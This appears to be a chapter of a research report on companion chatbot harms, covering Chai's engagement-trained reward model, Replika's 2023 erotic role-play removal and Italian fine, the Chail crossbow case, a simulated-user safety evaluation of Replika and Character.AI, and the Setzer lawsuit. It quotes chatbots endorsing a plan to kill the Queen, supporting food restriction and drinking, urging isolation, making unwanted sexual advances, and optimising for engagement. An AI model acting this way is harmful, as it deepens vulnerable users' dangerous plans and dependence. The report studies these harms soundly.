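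Real chat logs suggest which messages a reward for continued conversation would favor. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. When a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest lasted over 50% longer. These are correlations, and users who are already attached may both talk longer and draw out romantic replies. But a reward model learns from correlations, so if Chai's data had the same pattern, declarations of love would score highly whether or not they caused people to keep talking.

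Together, these studies make it plausible that Chai's reward favored replies that kept vulnerable users talking. None of them tested Chai's system, and the results from Meta and Slingshot AI show that the harm depends heavily on which signal a company rewards and what it balances against that signal. Irvine and colleagues don't describe anything that balanced Chai's reward.

In May 2023, according to Chai Research, Chai went beyond selecting replies and used reinforcement learning to adjust the underlying model, aiming to make it less likely that "a chat session ends". This gives the reward more influence over replies, because the model can learn to write ones it would hardly ever have produced before. When Zhu and colleagues trained a chatbot this way with their mixture of signals, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words, and users showed less insight and disengaged more. Selecting replies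 with the same mixture had not caused these problems. Chai Research lists revenue and screen time as goals for the research it began in November 2025, and reports that both rose by 25% after an upgrade the following month.

### Chai's case that safer replies keep users

Chai's researchers addressed part of the safety concern the month after the Belgian case became public. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) tested whether moderation drives users away. They assigned new users to one of five versions of the chatbot and compared how many returned after thirty days. A classifier scored 10,000 replies from each version for safety, with 100% as the safest score.

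| Version of the chatbot | Safety score | Retention compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J trained on literature | 50.5% | – |
| The same, trained further on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safer version, then trained on users' edits that passed a safety filter | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Safer version, then trained on all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all edits, with unsafe responses blocked in use | 62.2% | +34.5% |

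The edits are users' corrections to the chatbot's replies. Lu and colleagues concluded that a moderate amount of safety can increase retention. The last two rows support this best, since the two versions differ only in whether they block unsafe responses, and the one with blocking kept more users. This suggests that a platform can filter some content without losing users.

The rest of the table is less favorable. The chatbot trained on all the edits was the least safe of the five, yet it kept more users than the one trained on the filtered edits. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from users' edits may matter more for retention than safety does. They give no margins of error. If these were similar to the 4.5 points in the earlier retention test, blocking's 6.9-point advantage could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that the best safety score lies between 62.2% and 70.2%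 rests on far too few versions to be convincing.

"Safe" also had a narrow meaning in this study. The training-data filter screened for hate, sexual content and violence, and the paper does not list self-harm among its categories. The safety scores came from a public model for detecting toxic language, so a tender reply that asked a suicidal user to stay and talk all night would score as very safe. The study is therefore evidence against the view that moderation drives users away, but it doesn't address how a reward for longer conversations affects someone in crisis. Even so, in Chai's safety framework two months later, Lu and colleagues referred readers to this study for details of the base model's safety training.

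### Whether Pierre's conversations used the reward model

The logs can't establish whether Chai's reward model was connected to the death of Pierre, the Belgian man who had confided in Eliza for six weeks. Chai's paper and his death became public in the same month, and several of Eliza's last messages to him were questions, which tend to keep a conversation going. But a model trained on novels could ask such questions without any reward model.

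The dates also leave it unclear whether the reward model affected Pierre. Chai Research says it put its best-of-4 reward model into general use in March 2023. Pierre's widow would not give La Libre the date of his death, and the newspaper reported on 28 March only that she had been widowed for a few weeks. If that meant three weeks, he died around 7 March and began talking to Eliza in late January, so the model was in general use for his last few days at most. If he died in February, its general release came too late to affect him.

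Pierre could have encountered a chatbot trained this way earlier, in a test. The thirty-day retention trial must have started by about the beginning of March, because its results appeared in a paper published that month, and Chai had run shorter trials before then. The retention trial enrolled new users, and Pierre was a new user that winter, but he might equally have been in the comparison group or in no trial. Chai's founders told Vice that they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training on people's reactions, but the article doesn't give the date it reached users.

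Even the underlying model is uncertain for part of the period. Chai Research dates its first in-house 6-billion-parameter model to February 2023 and says it built the model because open-source models no longer met its users' needs. Pierre may therefore have talked to one model in the first weeks and another at the end, both under the name Eliza. Only Chai's records could show which models generated the replies he received and whether a reward model chose among them.

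## Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023

Replika failed its users in two opposite ways in early 2023. Some received unwanted sexual advances on an app that did not check whether they were adults. Then, in February, the company blocked sexual conversation without warning, even for people who thought of their companion as a partner or spouse.

Luka, a San Francisco company founded by Eugenia Kuyda, launched Replika in 2017. Basic conversation was free. Subscriptions cost about $20 a month or $70 a year, according to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Subscribers could make the companion a partner or spouse and take part in erotic role-play (ERP), or sexual conversation in character. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their Replika. The app earned around $2 million a month from paid features, according to Lincoln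 Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

### Unwanted advances and no age check

Luka's advertising promoted the sexual side of the app. Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023) describes ads that portrayed users as lonely and implied they could find sexual fulfillment by paying for role-play or "spicy selfies" from the companion.

Vice had reported in January that many users found their Replikas increasingly vulgar, even when the users had not started anything sexual. This also happened in the free version, which was not supposed to include romance. One man said his Replika had tried to role-play a rape after he told it to stop. A woman who used the app to cope with depression said hers had told her it dreamed of raping her. These accounts come from users and are supported by dozens of one-star app store reviews, but they do not show how common the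 problem was.

The sexual advances reached people who had not chosen a romantic persona, so the persona settings can't fully explain them. Training may have contributed. Luka later told Italy's data protection authority that it fine-tuned its model on users' reactions to replies, such as "like", "love" and "offensive", and on snippets of the surrounding conversation. If people who enjoyed sexual role-play reacted positively more often than other users, the model could have learned to write sexual replies for everyone. Nobody outside the company can check this without the training data.

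Replika did not stop children from receiving such replies. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an Italian emergency order, states that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The chatbot kept talking even when users said they were underage. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service banned only children under 13 and let teenagers use it with a parent's permission.

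Luka later told the Garante that its mobile app had blocked under-18s before the order and that all adult content was behind a paywall. In its final decision on these practices, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante found that Luka had no age check of any kind on 2 February 2023. The complaints about sexual messages in the free version also contradict Luka's claim about the paywall.

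### The removal and the partial reversal

The change unfolded over about two months:

- **January 2023:** As complaints about unwanted advances spread, some users began to worry that Luka would restrict romance. Kuyda assured them late in the month that "we're not taking anything away", according to giovanh (2023) in *replika your money or your wife*, a blog post that is very hostile to Luka but quotes its statements at length.
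- **2 February:** The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy.
- **3 February:** The authority made the order public. A Reddit account in Kuyda's name said that the sexual ads were no longer running and called them an unfortunate test. Shortly afterwards, users began to report that their Replikas refused sexual role-play.
- **12 February:** After an earlier post about unspecified "additional safety measures and filters", Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay". She said that Luka could not keep users safe while giving them access to unfiltered models.
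- **24 March:** Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, with ERP restored. New users did not get this option.

Users described losing more than erotic role-play. Replikas answered advances with "let's change the subject", and some no longer seemed to know who the user was. One user showed a Replika a screenshot in which it was the user's wife, and the bot replied that they were not a couple and that its decision was final. In an Insider interview quoted by giovanh, a man who had used the app since 2020 said it was as if his best friend had suffered a brain injury.

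The refusals were also inconsistent. When Vice's reporters tested the app, it mostly deflected their requests for sex one day and suggested a make-out session the next. Volunteer moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit kept links to suicide hotlines pinned to the top of the forum for more than a week.

Luka's public statements made matters worse. Its public relations firm said Replika did not offer sexual interactions and never would, although Luka had been advertising them. IBTimes UK reported that Kuyda told interviewers she had never meant to create an "adult toy". Yet giovanh cites an interview in which she said most paying subscribers had a romantic relationship with their Replika.

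When Luka restored the old version, its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". Users were still complaining about restrictions on erotic role-play roughly a year after the removal, according to *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps* in Links I Would Gchat You.

### Whether the Italian order caused the change

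De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as Luka's response to the Italian order. The timing supports this, but the order did not require Luka to remove any feature. The Garante told Luka to stop processing data from users in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days what it had done. It claimed no authority over users in other countries. Luka complied by blocking the app in Italy, so the order gave it no legal reason to remove role-play for American subscribers.

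Luka may also have started filtering conversations in January, before the order, as giovanh says. giovanh's post includes no dated tests to support this, and the Reddit posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected turned sharply negative only after 2 February. But the complaints about unwanted advances had already given Luka a reason to restrict sexual content.

Luka explained the change differently to users and to the Garante. In a statement to users on 12 February, Kuyda gave safety as the reason and did not mention Italy. In a letter to the Garante on 31 March, Luka listed the steps it had taken in response to the order, including limiting sexual conversations to people who had been active on 1 February.

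That letter is the strongest evidence connecting the order to the removal of ERP, but Luka was asking the authority to lift the order and had an incentive to present its restrictions as compliance. The letter also described the arrangement after the March reversal and did not explain why Luka had removed ERP from everyone in February. The order probably hastened a change that Luka already had reasons to make, but Luka itself chose to apply the change worldwide and without warning.

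### How blocking one topic changes the whole persona

Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that its filters recognized words, phrases and patterns associated with harmful behavior, such as self-harm, insults and murder, and prompted the model to change the subject or offer self-help resources. The refusals that users saw in February appear to be the same method applied to sexual content.

Such a filter will inevitably catch some harmless messages, because couples use many of the same words for affection and for sex. Even a small error rate matters in a long conversation. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the filter wrongly blocks 3% of ordinary messages. Over an evening of 50 messages, and treating the errors as independent,

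P(at least one wrongful refusal) = 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

The user would then meet a cold reply on most evenings without ever mentioning sex.

A scripted refusal can also affect later replies, because the model may continue in the same distant tone once the refusal is among the recent messages in its input. Refusals can change how users write, too. One man wrote that he had to check every comment to avoid triggering a script. Replikas tend to adopt a user's style of writing, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, so a user who starts to write cautiously may get more cautious replies.

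The filter may not have stopped the unwanted advances. One user complained that their Replika still tried to initiate intimacy, then refused when they responded. This could happen if the underlying model was unchanged and still generated advances, while the filter acted only on what followed. The filter would then reject users who wanted a sexual companion while still exposing others to advances they had never wanted.

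Replacing the model can change even more, since a new model will write different replies even if the companion keeps its name and memories. The user whose Replika denied that they were a couple had just received a notice about an upgrade to a "new advanced AI". Other users told IBTimes UK that their companions had become dull or had trouble remembering earlier conversations. Even users of the free version, who had no official access to ERP, noticed personality changes. A filter, a new model or both could have caused these problems, and users could not tell which.

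It isn't clear which models Replika used at the time. Luka told the Garante that it had designed "proprietary" models but did not name them. IBTimes UK, citing the company's website, describes a neural network combined with scripted dialogue. De Freitas and colleagues mention a mixture of methods that included large language models. They also cite a 2024 study of Replika users by Maples and colleagues with "GPT3-enabled chatbots" in its title. This suggests that Replika probably relied on OpenAI's GPT-3 at some point, but not that it still did in February 2023. Luka was also introducing a new model around the time it added the filters, so different users may have been talking to different models.

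### What De Freitas and colleagues measured

De Freitas and colleagues asked whether the removal had harmed users, and whether it did so because users felt they had lost their original companion. They use the term "identity discontinuity" for this feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual.

The researchers first surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. Another 120 users, whom Kuyda helped recruit, imagined permanently losing various things. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet, and 47 for a favorite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favorite app as to lose their Replika, but to mourn the Replika more. This suggests that they were attached to it as more than a useful product.

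To study the removal, the researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They treated posts from 3 February onwards as coming after the change. The average number of posts per day rose from 93 to 374. Software classified about 23 posts a day as negative in tone and 24 as positive before the change, and 141 as negative and 60 as positive afterwards.

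Posts on online forums can become gloomier for many reasons, so the team made the same before-and-after comparison for early February 2022 and for "Ask Replika", an unrelated update in June 2023.

| Event | Change in share of negative posts | Change in share of positive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of ERP, February 2023 | +11 points | −9 points |
| Same dates in 2022, no removal | −1 point | +4 points |
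| "Ask Replika" update, June 2023 | −4 points | +3 points |

The differences in negative posts between the removal period and the two comparison periods had effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 1.84 and 1.87. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. Because each data point here is a day rather than a person, the result shows that the mood on the forums changed dramatically but does not measure how badly an average user suffered.

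The evidence on mental health is more limited. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". The number of posts containing them rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, while the number mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The fivefold increase in the share of posts with these phrases is unlikely to be due to chance, but it involves few posts, and the phrases range from loneliness to suicidal thoughts. Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the Replika and 40 described the Replika as lost.

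People who post on Reddit are unlikely to represent all Replika users, and those who were upset had more reason to post. The data also end in February, so they cannot show whether users recovered when Luka brought back the old version. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work cannot prove cause and effect. It also cannot separate the effect of losing erotic role-play from the effect of broader changes in the chatbot's personality, which happened at about the same time.

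They therefore ran experiments with imaginary updates. In one, 320 users of various companion apps read that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Some also read that they could return to the original. Without that option, a cold companion produced an average mourning score of 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for an unchanged one. The option to go back reduced the score for a cold companion to 39 (d = 0.44) but raised the score for an unchanged one to 16, perhaps because participants suspected a hidden change.

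Participants who felt that the companion had lost its identity also expected to mourn it more, and this feeling statistically accounted for most of the effect of the cold update. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the randomly assigned groups because participants rated both identity loss and mourning on the same page, so the two answers could easily have influenced each other.

In another experiment, with 302 participants, even an improvement to the companion's language skills raised mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. When the improvement meant that the companion could also be in love with more than 600 other people, mourning rose to 40. These results support the idea that people can grieve over a change outside the sexual part of the relationship. But participants reported how they expected to feel about an invented update, and a real one might affect them more or less.

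### Whether removing an unsafe feature can harm people

The removal distressed some users, although the feature had been harming others. In an Insider interview that giovanh quotes, a man named Richard said that losing his Replika had left him severely depressed and thinking of suicide. Another man, who had talked to his companion for three years, wrote that shutting the app down would have hurt less. He had always known that she was a machine, but Luka had promised that she would never reject him. In the blog post, giovanh holds Kuyda responsible for deaths but does not identify anyone who died because of the change.

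If accounts like these are accurate, restricting an unsafe feature can also be unsafe. Adults who relied on a companion for support lost it at the same time as children who should never have had access to it.

A common reply is that Luka had created the dependence, so restoring the old companion only restored the dependence. The company advertised romance, charged for it and encouraged people to think of a Replika as a partner. In a January 2025 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, three advocacy groups alleged that Luka had deliberately designed the app to foster emotional dependence, according to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Richard himself doubted that Replika had ever been safe and called it "highly addictive".

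The reply is convincing about who was responsible, but it doesn't justify an abrupt removal. A company that has encouraged people to depend on its product has more reason to be careful when it takes the product away. Many users were probably lonely before they installed the app, so the design was not the only cause of their dependence.

Luka could also have avoided much of the conflict. An age check would have protected children, and a setting that kept sexual content off until a user asked for it would have protected adults who didn't want it. Adults who had paid for role-play could have kept it under both measures. In an open letter to Kuyda, a user proposed this kind of setting and asked why the company filtered intimacy but still allowed violence.

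A more gradual change would therefore have started immediately with those two protections. Luka would have stopped selling ERP before withdrawing it, told subscribers what would change and when, and offered automatic refunds. It could also have provided its own support for people in distress instead of leaving that to volunteers on Reddit.

Keeping the rest of the persona intact would have been harder. Luka could have replayed ordinary conversations with the old and new versions, then checked whether the companion still remembered shared events and responded warmly to a remark such as "I missed you". De Freitas and colleagues recommend such tests, possibly with help from psychologists and users, and suggest letting people return to earlier versions.

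Letting users return to an old version also brings back its faults, including any tendency to make unwanted advances, and works only while the company keeps that version running. The rival app Soulmate AI, for example, later shut down unexpectedly. In the experiment, people who could go back still expected to mourn a companion that turned cold far more than an unchanged one. De Freitas and colleagues did not compare sudden changes with gradual ones, so it is unclear how much advance notice would help.

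### The 5 million euro fine

In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met several conditions, including an age gate and a clearer privacy policy. Luka had promised that users in Italy would get no sexual content. They could pay for a romantic version, and Luka argued that the payment card would be an additional check on their age.

The Garante fined Luka 5 million euros in a decision dated 10 April 2025, which it announced the following month in *AI* (2025). It based the fine entirely on data protection law and the state of the app on 2 February 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data, including developing its language model. Its privacy policy was incomplete, partly misleading and available only in English. The app also had no age check, which exposed children to sexually explicit replies. The fine did not concern the removal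 of ERP or the distress that followed.

Luka did not respond when the Garante sent it the allegations in February 2024. In earlier letters, Luka had argued that the Dutch authority should handle the case because the company had staff in the Netherlands, but it gave no evidence of an office there.

The Garante also found that Luka's newer age check was easy to defeat. A child could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one without losing access. Someone who failed the check was supposed to wait 24 hours before trying again, but could get in at once with a private browser window and a different email address. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining problems with its privacy policy. It opened a separate investigation into how the company trains its model.

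Luka appears to have appealed. According to a note on the published decision, the publication of the order, which is part of the penalty, does not apply while an appeal is pending. In a similar case brought by OpenAI, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) recorded that filing the appeal had automatically suspended the same part of the penalty. The court annulled OpenAI's 15 million euro fine in March 2026, largely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). It is uncertain whether the same reasoning would help Luka, and no ruling on its appeal appears to have been reported.

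## Replika's agreement with harmful plans

On 25 December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old from Southampton, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. Since 2 December he had exchanged 5,280 messages (more than 200 a day) with Sarai, a Replika persona he had created, according to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023).

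Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a high-security psychiatric hospital. Before sentencing, he had to decide how ill Chail had been and since when (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). He had reports from three psychiatrists and heard six days of psychiatric evidence, far more than outsiders have about Pierre, the Belgian man who confided in Eliza.

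### What Sarai wrote

The prosecution selected messages for the court and shared them with journalists, so the published extracts are a small part of the log. On 5 December, Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." When he asked whether it still loved him, it answered, "Absolutely I do," according to BBC News' *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

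On 17 December, he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai called this "very wise" and, when he asked why, told him he was very well trained. When he asked whether he would be able to do it, Sarai said he would, according to the London Review of Books' *Horny Robot Baby Voice*. Vice's *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen With Crossbow Encouraged by AI Chatbot* adds that Sarai said he could do it "even if she's at Windsor". Five days later, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that he could.

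Sarai did not always agree with Chail. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

Chail asked Sarai whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it didn't think so. On 18 December, he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming. It broke character and called itself "a robot through and through", but the next day it told him their love was real. In the published extracts, Sarai never objects to the killing itself or urges Chail to get help.

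Mirroring explains most of these contradictions. Sarai expressed admiration for Chail when he presented himself as an assassin, admitted to being a program when he accused it of being one, and professed real love when he wanted it. The clearest exception is its message that his purpose was to live.

### What the conversations could have contributed

Chail's plan was older than his relationship with Sarai. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where British troops killed Indian civilians. That spring he applied for police and military jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that the idea of killing the Queen also predated Chail's mental illness.

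The judge could not say exactly when Chail became psychotic, but thought it was September 2021 at the earliest. He thought Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas. Chail identified as a Sith Lord, a type of *Star Wars* villain, and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot.

Replika therefore didn't give Chail the idea or lead him to buy the weapon, but it may have strengthened his resolve. Two psychiatrists thought this possible, though they disagreed about whether he was psychotic. Dr Brown, who was treating him, said his lonely, depressed and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to have given. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, saw no psychosis but thought the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

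Chail also told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor". Even this is hard to attribute to the app, because by "Sarai" he may have meant the app, a female voice he had reported hearing since childhood, or both. After his arrest, he said the voice and the app were the same person.

The conversations may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told police that while hiding in the grounds, he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and decided to approach the officer. Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the plan because he remembered Sarai's words. If so, a single reply that opposed him still influenced him two weeks later, and more such replies might have stopped him sooner.

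Sarai, a companion chatbot, approved of Chail's murder plan when he described it. He had hidden the plan from nearly everyone else, and wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. The case cannot show whether he would have gone to Windsor if Sarai had disagreed with him from the start.

Chail named his target to Sarai eight days before his arrest, which would have left time for a human reviewer to read the conversation and alert the police. The judge's account mentions no such intervention, and BBC News had received no response from Replika when it published its report.

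Cases like Chail's appear to be rare. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, lists several attackers who used AI tools for planning, but describes Chail as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalise someone towards political violence. But Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism law, examined seven ways in which generative AI could contribute to terrorism in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* and called radicalisation by chatbots "the most difficult problem". Criminal cases also leave out people whose companions endorsed plans they never carried out.

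### Nine simulated users

Several years after Chail's arrest, Prerna Juneja and Lika Lomidze of Seattle University tested whether Replika still affirmed dangerous statements. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, they created nine simulated users. Eight formed four pairs, each a man and a woman with the same condition: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder. The ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. A clinical psychologist reviewed all nine.

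Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users. The researchers chose it partly because it could stay in role on sensitive subjects without frequent safety warnings. Before each message went to Replika, a second step scored it from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the user and the scenario. Gemini rewrote messages that scored below 0.8, up to twice.

Juneja and Lomidze paid for Replika accounts and set the companion to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each simulated user first spent about 40 exchanges getting acquainted with it, because companion apps may treat a new account differently from one with a history. Each user then went through four scenarios written for their condition and five shared by all users. There were 25 scenarios in total, each lasting about 15 exchanges. The test produced 1,674 exchanges, and OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's replies as harmful or not.

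According to the paper, GPT-5 judged 15.2% of the replies harmful, but the share calculated from the paper's table of user types is about 14.2%. The higher figure seems to count a reply more than once if the user's message had several labels. Both figures appear to include the getting-acquainted conversations, where harm was rare. Without them, the share rises to about 18%.

The rate varied greatly by scenario. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

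| Simulated user | Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Wants encouragement to make up for having eaten | 62.5% (20 of 32) |
| PTSD | Drinks every night to cope with flashbacks | 56.2% (18 of 32) |
| All nine users | Sexual role-play that turns dangerous | 48.6% (70 of 144) |
| Depression | Wants to withdraw from friends | 46.9% (15 of 32) |
| Incel | Imagines violent revenge | 31.2% (5 of 16) |
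| Depression | Thinks others would be better off without them | 0% (0 of 32) |

Some replies were clearly bad. When a user with an eating disorder vowed to restrict food, Replika promised to support the plan "no matter what". It told the user who drank every night, "I won't let anyone interfere with what's helping you cope right now." It told the depressed user who was pulling away from friends, "You don't need anyone else." That last reply would also suit a company that wants users to spend more time with its app, but the study can't show whether Replika's training encouraged it.

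Dangerous sexual role-play accounts for almost three in ten of the harmful replies, so the overall rate does not measure how often Replika agrees with self-harm or violence.

The results on suicidal thoughts are more reassuring. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario the researchers called active suicidal ideation, and two out of 32 in a milder one. Luka's self-harm filters may have helped. But even in the more serious scenario, the user felt like a burden to others and, unlike Chail and Pierre, did not announce a plan to die.

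### Why support becomes unsafe when the user has a plan

Juneja and Lomidze divided the companion's replies into four categories and had GPT-5 assign each reply to one of them:

- **Supportive or mirroring (90.9%):** the reply validates the user's feelings, repeats their view or goes along with what they want.
- **Neutral (4.4%):** it offers facts, small talk or a brief acknowledgement.
- **Redirection (3.3%):** it moves the conversation to a safer topic or suggests a way to cope.
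- **Boundary-keeping (1.4%):** it refuses, sets a limit or directs the user to help.

The same supportive style was usually harmless after an ordinary message and usually harmful after a plan:

P(harmful | supportive reply, user states a plan) = 71.8%

P(harmful | supportive reply, neutral or constructive message) ≈ 5%

The second figure is calculated from the paper's detailed results. A "plan" here includes any intention or request to do something risky, such as handing over bank details.

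A companion chatbot can accept a user's feelings about an awful day without endorsing any action. A plan combines a feeling with something the user intends to do, and often with a request for approval or help, so a reply that supports the whole message also supports the action. For example, when a simulated trauma survivor wanted help re-enacting what had happened to her, Replika replied, "What do you need me to do first?"

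A companion's approval may matter more when nobody else knows about the plan, because nobody else can offer a different view. Chail had hidden his plan from his family. Valentina Pitardi, a researcher who has studied Replika, told BBC News that constant agreement reinforces what a user is already thinking and can accentuate negative feelings.

Emotion-classification software labelled 39.8% of the replies as curious, the most common label, 20.7% as caring, and almost none as disapproving. Curious questions may reveal how serious a plan is, but they can also help advance it. When the incel user wanted to organise other men online to make people notice them, Replika asked how they could work together on it.

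A companion can set a limit warmly. Caring was the most common emotion even among Replika's 23 boundary-keeping replies. A companion can say that it is worried about the user and won't help with the plan, much as Sarai told Chail that it wanted to prevent his death. But 18 of the 23 replies came in conversations with the incel user, who was hostile to others, and none came in those with the depressed or anxious users. In one of the 18, the persona said it was frightened when he ignored its objections during a sexual role-play. Replika therefore hardly ever set limits with users who were a danger to themselves.

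### The same test on Character.AI

The researchers repeated the procedure on Character.AI with two personas, Boyfriend and Arranged Girlfriend. They chose neutral characters because others on the platform, with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend", could have inflated the results. Across 1,586 exchanges, GPT-5 judged 35.7% of replies harmful, more than twice Replika's rate.

When users stated a plan, Character.AI's supportive replies were harmful slightly less often than Replika's, at 60.3%. But when users expressed harmful beliefs, such as being worthless or hating all women, 34.6% of Character.AI's supportive replies were harmful, compared with 13.8% of Replika's.

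Character.AI's replies were also less emotional. The classifier labelled 46.9% of them neutral and 15.1% caring, while disapproval was again below 1%. This suggests that a companion can go along with dangerous ideas without being especially warm, and that the lack of objection may matter more than warmth.

The comparison can't show whether the model, personas or safeguards made Character.AI worse, because the two apps differ in all three. Two characters also can't represent a catalogue written largely by users.

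### How much weight the figures can bear

The highest rates come from very few conversations. The 31.2% rate for violent fantasies is five replies out of 16, all to the same simulated user in one scenario. Replies within a conversation also influence each other, so 20 harmful replies from two conversations are much weaker evidence than 20 from separate conversations.

The simulated users were also unusually persistent. If a message strayed from the scenario, the scoring step prompted Gemini to return to it. A real user might have dropped the subject after a gentle redirection, a benefit the study would have missed. But a real relationship can last for months, and a companion's approval may influence someone as attached as Chail far more than a short test can measure.

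GPT-5 applied a strict standard for harm, since its instructions counted a reply as harmful if it failed to challenge a harmful belief. When the incel user insisted that women's nature explained his failures, Replika replied that he seemed "to have found a sense of certainty in this idea". GPT-5 marked this as harmful, although a therapist might say something similar before questioning the belief. The labels also don't distinguish such replies from an outright promise to help.

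The researchers checked 250 of GPT-5's safety labels by hand and agreed with 86.8% of them. This is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 identified harmful replies, because if about 15% of the replies were harmful, labeling every reply harmless would have matched the researchers' judgment about 85% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many harmful replies GPT-5 missed or how many harmless ones it flagged by mistake.

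Juneja and Lomidze found that Replika could endorse dangerous behavior in ordinary language, on paid accounts, without technical tricks to bypass its safeguards. They deliberately chose situations that could go wrong, so their results don't show how often Replika harms its actual users.

The study can't separate the effects of Replika's persona from those of its underlying model, because the researchers had access only to the finished app. Every companion in the study was a romantic partner, a role that may encourage agreement. Running the same scenarios in friend mode would have tested the effect of that role, if Replika used the same model and filters in both modes. Only Luka could have run the scenarios with a different model behind the same persona.

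## Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent about ten months talking to personas on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024, his mother, the lawyer Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

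Setzer's death and his use of the app appear to be undisputed. Almost everything else comes from Garcia's side, as allegations or as screenshots her lawyers selected.

### What Garcia alleged and what the logs show

According to *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14. By early summer he was spending more time alone in his room, and he quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. The school cited him six times for arriving late because he couldn't wake up. He paid for a $9.99 monthly subscription with his snack money.

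Setzer's parents found a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less social media. Neither they nor the therapist knew about his conversations with the chatbots. Garcia alleges that the app caused his decline. The timing is consistent with her claim but isn't enough to prove it.

Most of Sewell's conversations were with *Game of Thrones* characters. Garcia alleges that several of them, and a teacher character, took part in sexual role-play with him even though he had mentioned his age in his chats. The complaint reproduces some of these messages. He also talked to at least two characters that offered emotional support, including one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Garcia didn't have the full record of those chats, and the complaint doesn't quote what these two characters told him.

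The complaint also quotes a conversation with Daenerys about suicide. Garcia alleges that the persona kept returning to the subject after Sewell raised it. When it asked whether he had a plan, he answered that he was considering something but didn't know if it would work. It replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." A counselor who asked about a plan would then have tried to keep him safe. Garcia also alleges that in a 2023 conversation, a chatbot ignored his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the exchange towards sex.

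On 23 February 2024, Sewell got into trouble at school and his parents took away his phone. He wrote in his journal that he was hurting because he couldn't stop thinking about "Dany". Five days later he found the phone. Garcia, citing the police report, says his last act was to log on to Character.AI and tell Dany he was coming home. She quoted the exchange to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025). Sewell asked, "What if I told you I could come home to you right now?" and the persona answered, "Please do, my sweet king." The complaint alleges that he died seconds later.

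The published exchange is incomplete. Garcia testified that Sewell had made other statements in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to, because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets.

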